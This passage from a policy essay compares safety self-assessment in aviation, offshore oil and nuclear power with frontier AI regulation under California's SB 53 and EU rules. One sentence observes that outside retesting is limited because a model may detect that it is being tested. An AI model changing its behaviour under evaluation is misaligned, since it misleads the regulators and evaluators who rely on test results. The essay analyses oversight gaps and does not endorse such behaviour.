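The description was technically accurate, and Boeing says it repeatedly told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS by name and called it new. But the choice seems to have affected how closely the FAA looked. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes a government watchdog's finding that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. California's SB 53 similarly lets developers determine which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new report.

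The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, also reviewed the certification. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the FAA's process for modified aircraft worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function."

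Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing checked the rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, and observing how pilots reacted. But it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms. Before the first crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

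Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the same rating. Its assumption that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem was consistent with FAA guidance. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic," while federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

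The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and one of them agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that delegation, which most aviation regulators use, need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing was short of resources, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

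The case only partly fits the definition of performative compliance. Boeing did real engineering tests, and in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and deception is more than empty paperwork. Only one of the pilots later stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. The case still fits in part because both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules, so an aircraft could comply and still have a deadly flaw.

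The case also shows that having a lot to lose doesn't guarantee a careful assessment. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo, and it described MCAS in a way that reduced scrutiny. The crashes cost the company more than $20 billion.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The defense company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. A safety case is a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

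In 2009, the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published the Nimrod Review, his investigation for the British government. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot air duct. The people involved had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified," and did not disclose this when it presented the work as finished. The Ministry of Defence supervised the project poorly. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported signing off the work but had not checked it properly.

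This suggests that performative compliance doesn't require a strong conflict of interest. BAE Systems wanted to complete a contract, but the ministry was responsible for the aircraft and crews and had no commercial reason to put them at risk. Its staff already believed the aircraft was safe, so they did not use the safety case to test that belief. An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake if several earlier models had caused no serious harm. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having them written by people inside the organization who would use them.

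### Offshore platforms and nuclear plants

Self-assessment has a better record in Britain's offshore oil industry. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry and found that a government inspection the month before had been too superficial to be a useful test of safety. Britain had relied heavily on detailed rules for platforms, but Cullen recommended that operators assess their own major hazards in safety cases, which gave them more choice of method.

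But under regulations adopted in 1992, an operator may not run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has accepted its safety case. The law also requires the operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, not just describe them honestly. HSE's guidance set a numerical limit for the refuge where workers shelter during a fire. The chance of an accident making it unusable before people could escape was not to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year.

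Operators built better refuges and fire protection, and serious oil and gas leaks became less common, but the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from that of new equipment rules and better technology. Companies' practice could also diverge over time from what their documents described. HSE inspectors visited about 100 installations and found that many operators had neglected the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, as HSE reported in 2007.

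The nuclear industry uses probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the chance of a severe accident from the chances of the failures that would lead to it. Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once in 100 years, the backup pump fails once in 100 attempts, and the operators fail to fix the problem one time in 10. Multiplying these gives one severe accident in 100,000 years. Unlike PRAM's scores, these are probabilities, and plants keep records of how often pumps fail. But multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood could disable both the main cooling and the backup pump, the true risk would be much higher.

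The first major US study of this kind, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism for understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had dominated safety planning. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

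In 1988 the NRC asked every US nuclear plant to search for its own weaknesses, and operators identified hundreds of improvements they had made or planned. This is strong evidence that the assessments affected practice, because the improvements were specific changes to particular plants. The NRC could also check whether the changes were made, since it stations inspectors at every operating plant.

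A good risk estimate does not prevent an accident if nobody has to act on it. In 2008 the Japanese power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of almost 16 meters could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. Management asked for further study instead of building defenses, and a tsunami in 2011 led to three meltdowns. TEPCO delayed even though it had plenty to lose from such an accident, and the meltdowns left it dependent on a government rescue.

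### What separated the failures from the successes

| Case | Who examined the conclusions? | Did the company have to meet an outside limit or duty? | Could the authority stop operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Yes, but some of the guidance was out of date | Yes, but it knew too little about MCAS |
| Nimrod | An adviser that did not check properly | Yes, but the ministry largely supervised itself | Yes, but it assumed the aircraft was safe |
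| British offshore platforms after 1992 | HSE's specialists | Yes, to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | Yes |
| US nuclear plants | The NRC, with inspectors at each plant | Yes, the NRC's safety rules | Yes |
| Frontier AI in California | Nobody has to | No | No, though the state can seek a fine if a release breaks the developer's framework |
| Frontier AI in the EU | The European Commission, if it chooses | Yes, to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |

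Formal authority was not enough, since the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX and the ministry could have grounded the Nimrod. The more successful regulators also had specialists who examined the conclusions, inspectors who saw the equipment, and long records of leaks, fires and pump failures to check operators' estimates against. These are only a few famous cases, from industries that differ in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest which conditions matter.

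California's law requires neither an outside review nor any reduction of risk. The EU requires developers to mitigate systemic risk but sets no fixed limit. The Commission can review developers' conclusions but doesn't have to. Much will therefore depend on whether it examines them as closely as HSE examines a safety case, or knows as little about them as the FAA knew about MCAS.

### The case for leaving choices to developers

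The offshore example also supports giving companies discretion, because Britain moved away from detailed rules after a disaster. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by leaving the methods to developers while giving legislators evidence for better rules later. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned.

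Fixed rules can become outdated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some FAA regulations and guidance were out of date when the 737 MAX was certified, and called for updated guidance on how quickly pilots notice and respond to failures. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the existing guidance but turned out to be wrong. AI changes much faster than aircraft. If a legislature had required one test of dangerous biological knowledge in 2023, developers might still be running it after every new model could pass it. Developers also know their models better than any official, and a detailed rulebook might encourage them to stop looking for dangers once they had completed the required checks.

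These are good reasons to let developers choose their methods, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable or whether anyone checks their work. British platform operators choose their own methods, but the regulator decides whether to accept the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 doesn't require developers to mitigate catastrophic risk at all. California could add that requirement without prescribing a particular safeguard.

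Letting developers choose how to assess risk can also weaken the evidence that is supposed to justify giving them that choice. Suppose three developers assess the same cyber risk. One tests its model with internet access, another tests without it, and the third asks its own experts. If all three report a "low" risk, legislators can't tell which model is the most dangerous or whether the risk has grown since the previous year. Performative assessments would be worse, because legislators would base new rules on documents that don't reflect what the companies do.

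Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably reply that nobody knows how to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to set a limit comparable to the one for arsenic in water, and that a badly chosen number could give false reassurance. SB 53 has also been in effect for less than a year, and Ziosi calls it a first step. Public frameworks have already given outsiders something to enforce, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Illinois has since added an audit requirement and New York has created an office that can ask for more information, which is roughly how a law designed to be improved should develop.

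The reply is a stronger objection to numerical limits than to other requirements. A legislature can require full assessments instead of summaries, or make every developer run a few common tests alongside its own, without knowing the right level of risk. The events of 2026 also raise doubts about whether SB 53 is producing the evidence it was supposed to produce. The public learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from the companies' voluntary announcements, and the state said the intrusion fell below the threshold for a required report.

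### Where frontier AI differs from privacy

The privacy lesson is less worrying for frontier AI partly because only a small number of companies train the most advanced models, whereas a huge number of websites handle personal information. METR needed roughly half a year of one person's work to assess one risk at Anthropic. At that rate, assessing five risks at each of ten developers would take about 25 person-years. That is far too much for a small nonprofit to take on every few months, but a government could do it, given that the NRC employs thousands of people.

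The few companies involved also get far more attention than a typical website. Journalists, investors, competitors and advocacy groups read their safety frameworks and compare successive versions. The news site could lower a risk score without anyone noticing, but a large AI developer that weakens a public commitment can expect criticism within days. Critics can only examine what the company publishes, though, and they have less to compare when a framework is vague.

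Outsiders can also rerun a developer's capability tests, whereas nobody can measure a reader's loss of dignity. This advantage is only partial, because the results depend on the test conditions and on whether the model detects signs of a test.

Performative compliance is more dangerous with catastrophic risk than with privacy, partly because nobody can compare a developer's estimates with past results. Privacy regulators lack good measurements of harm, but they can learn from complaints, data breaches and lawsuits. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws address, and the lack of disasters is only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, four years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual chance above about 53 percent. It would take about 300 such years to show that the chance was below 1 percent.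 Each new model may also change the risk, so even a long period without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the latest model is safe.

An undetected mistake would also be harder to repair. If the news site underestimates the harm from its cookie, a regulator can later order it to remove the cookie and perhaps compensate readers, although some harm will remain. If a developer underestimates the chance that its model will help someone start an epidemic, there may be no clear evidence of the mistake until the epidemic begins. A small proportion of performative assessments could therefore matter much more than it would in privacy.

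Secrecy also makes frontier AI risk assessments harder to check than privacy assessments. A researcher can visit the news site and record which companies its page contacts, without asking permission. If a model exists only on its developer's computers, outsiders can't examine it unless the developer allows it or a public authority has the power to demand access. Developers have good safety reasons for some of this secrecy, but it also makes a poor assessment harder to detect.

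Finally, frontier AI changes too fast for the kind of review that works in slower industries. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received approval in March 2017, and even that was not enough time for the FAA to understand MCAS. AI developers may release several models a year. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, by which time readers needed to know about newer models. A regulator that waited for each finished assessment would often be checking a model the developer had already replaced. The NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at each plant may suit this pace better, because inspectors inside a company could follow a test as it ran and see whether anyone acted on the result.
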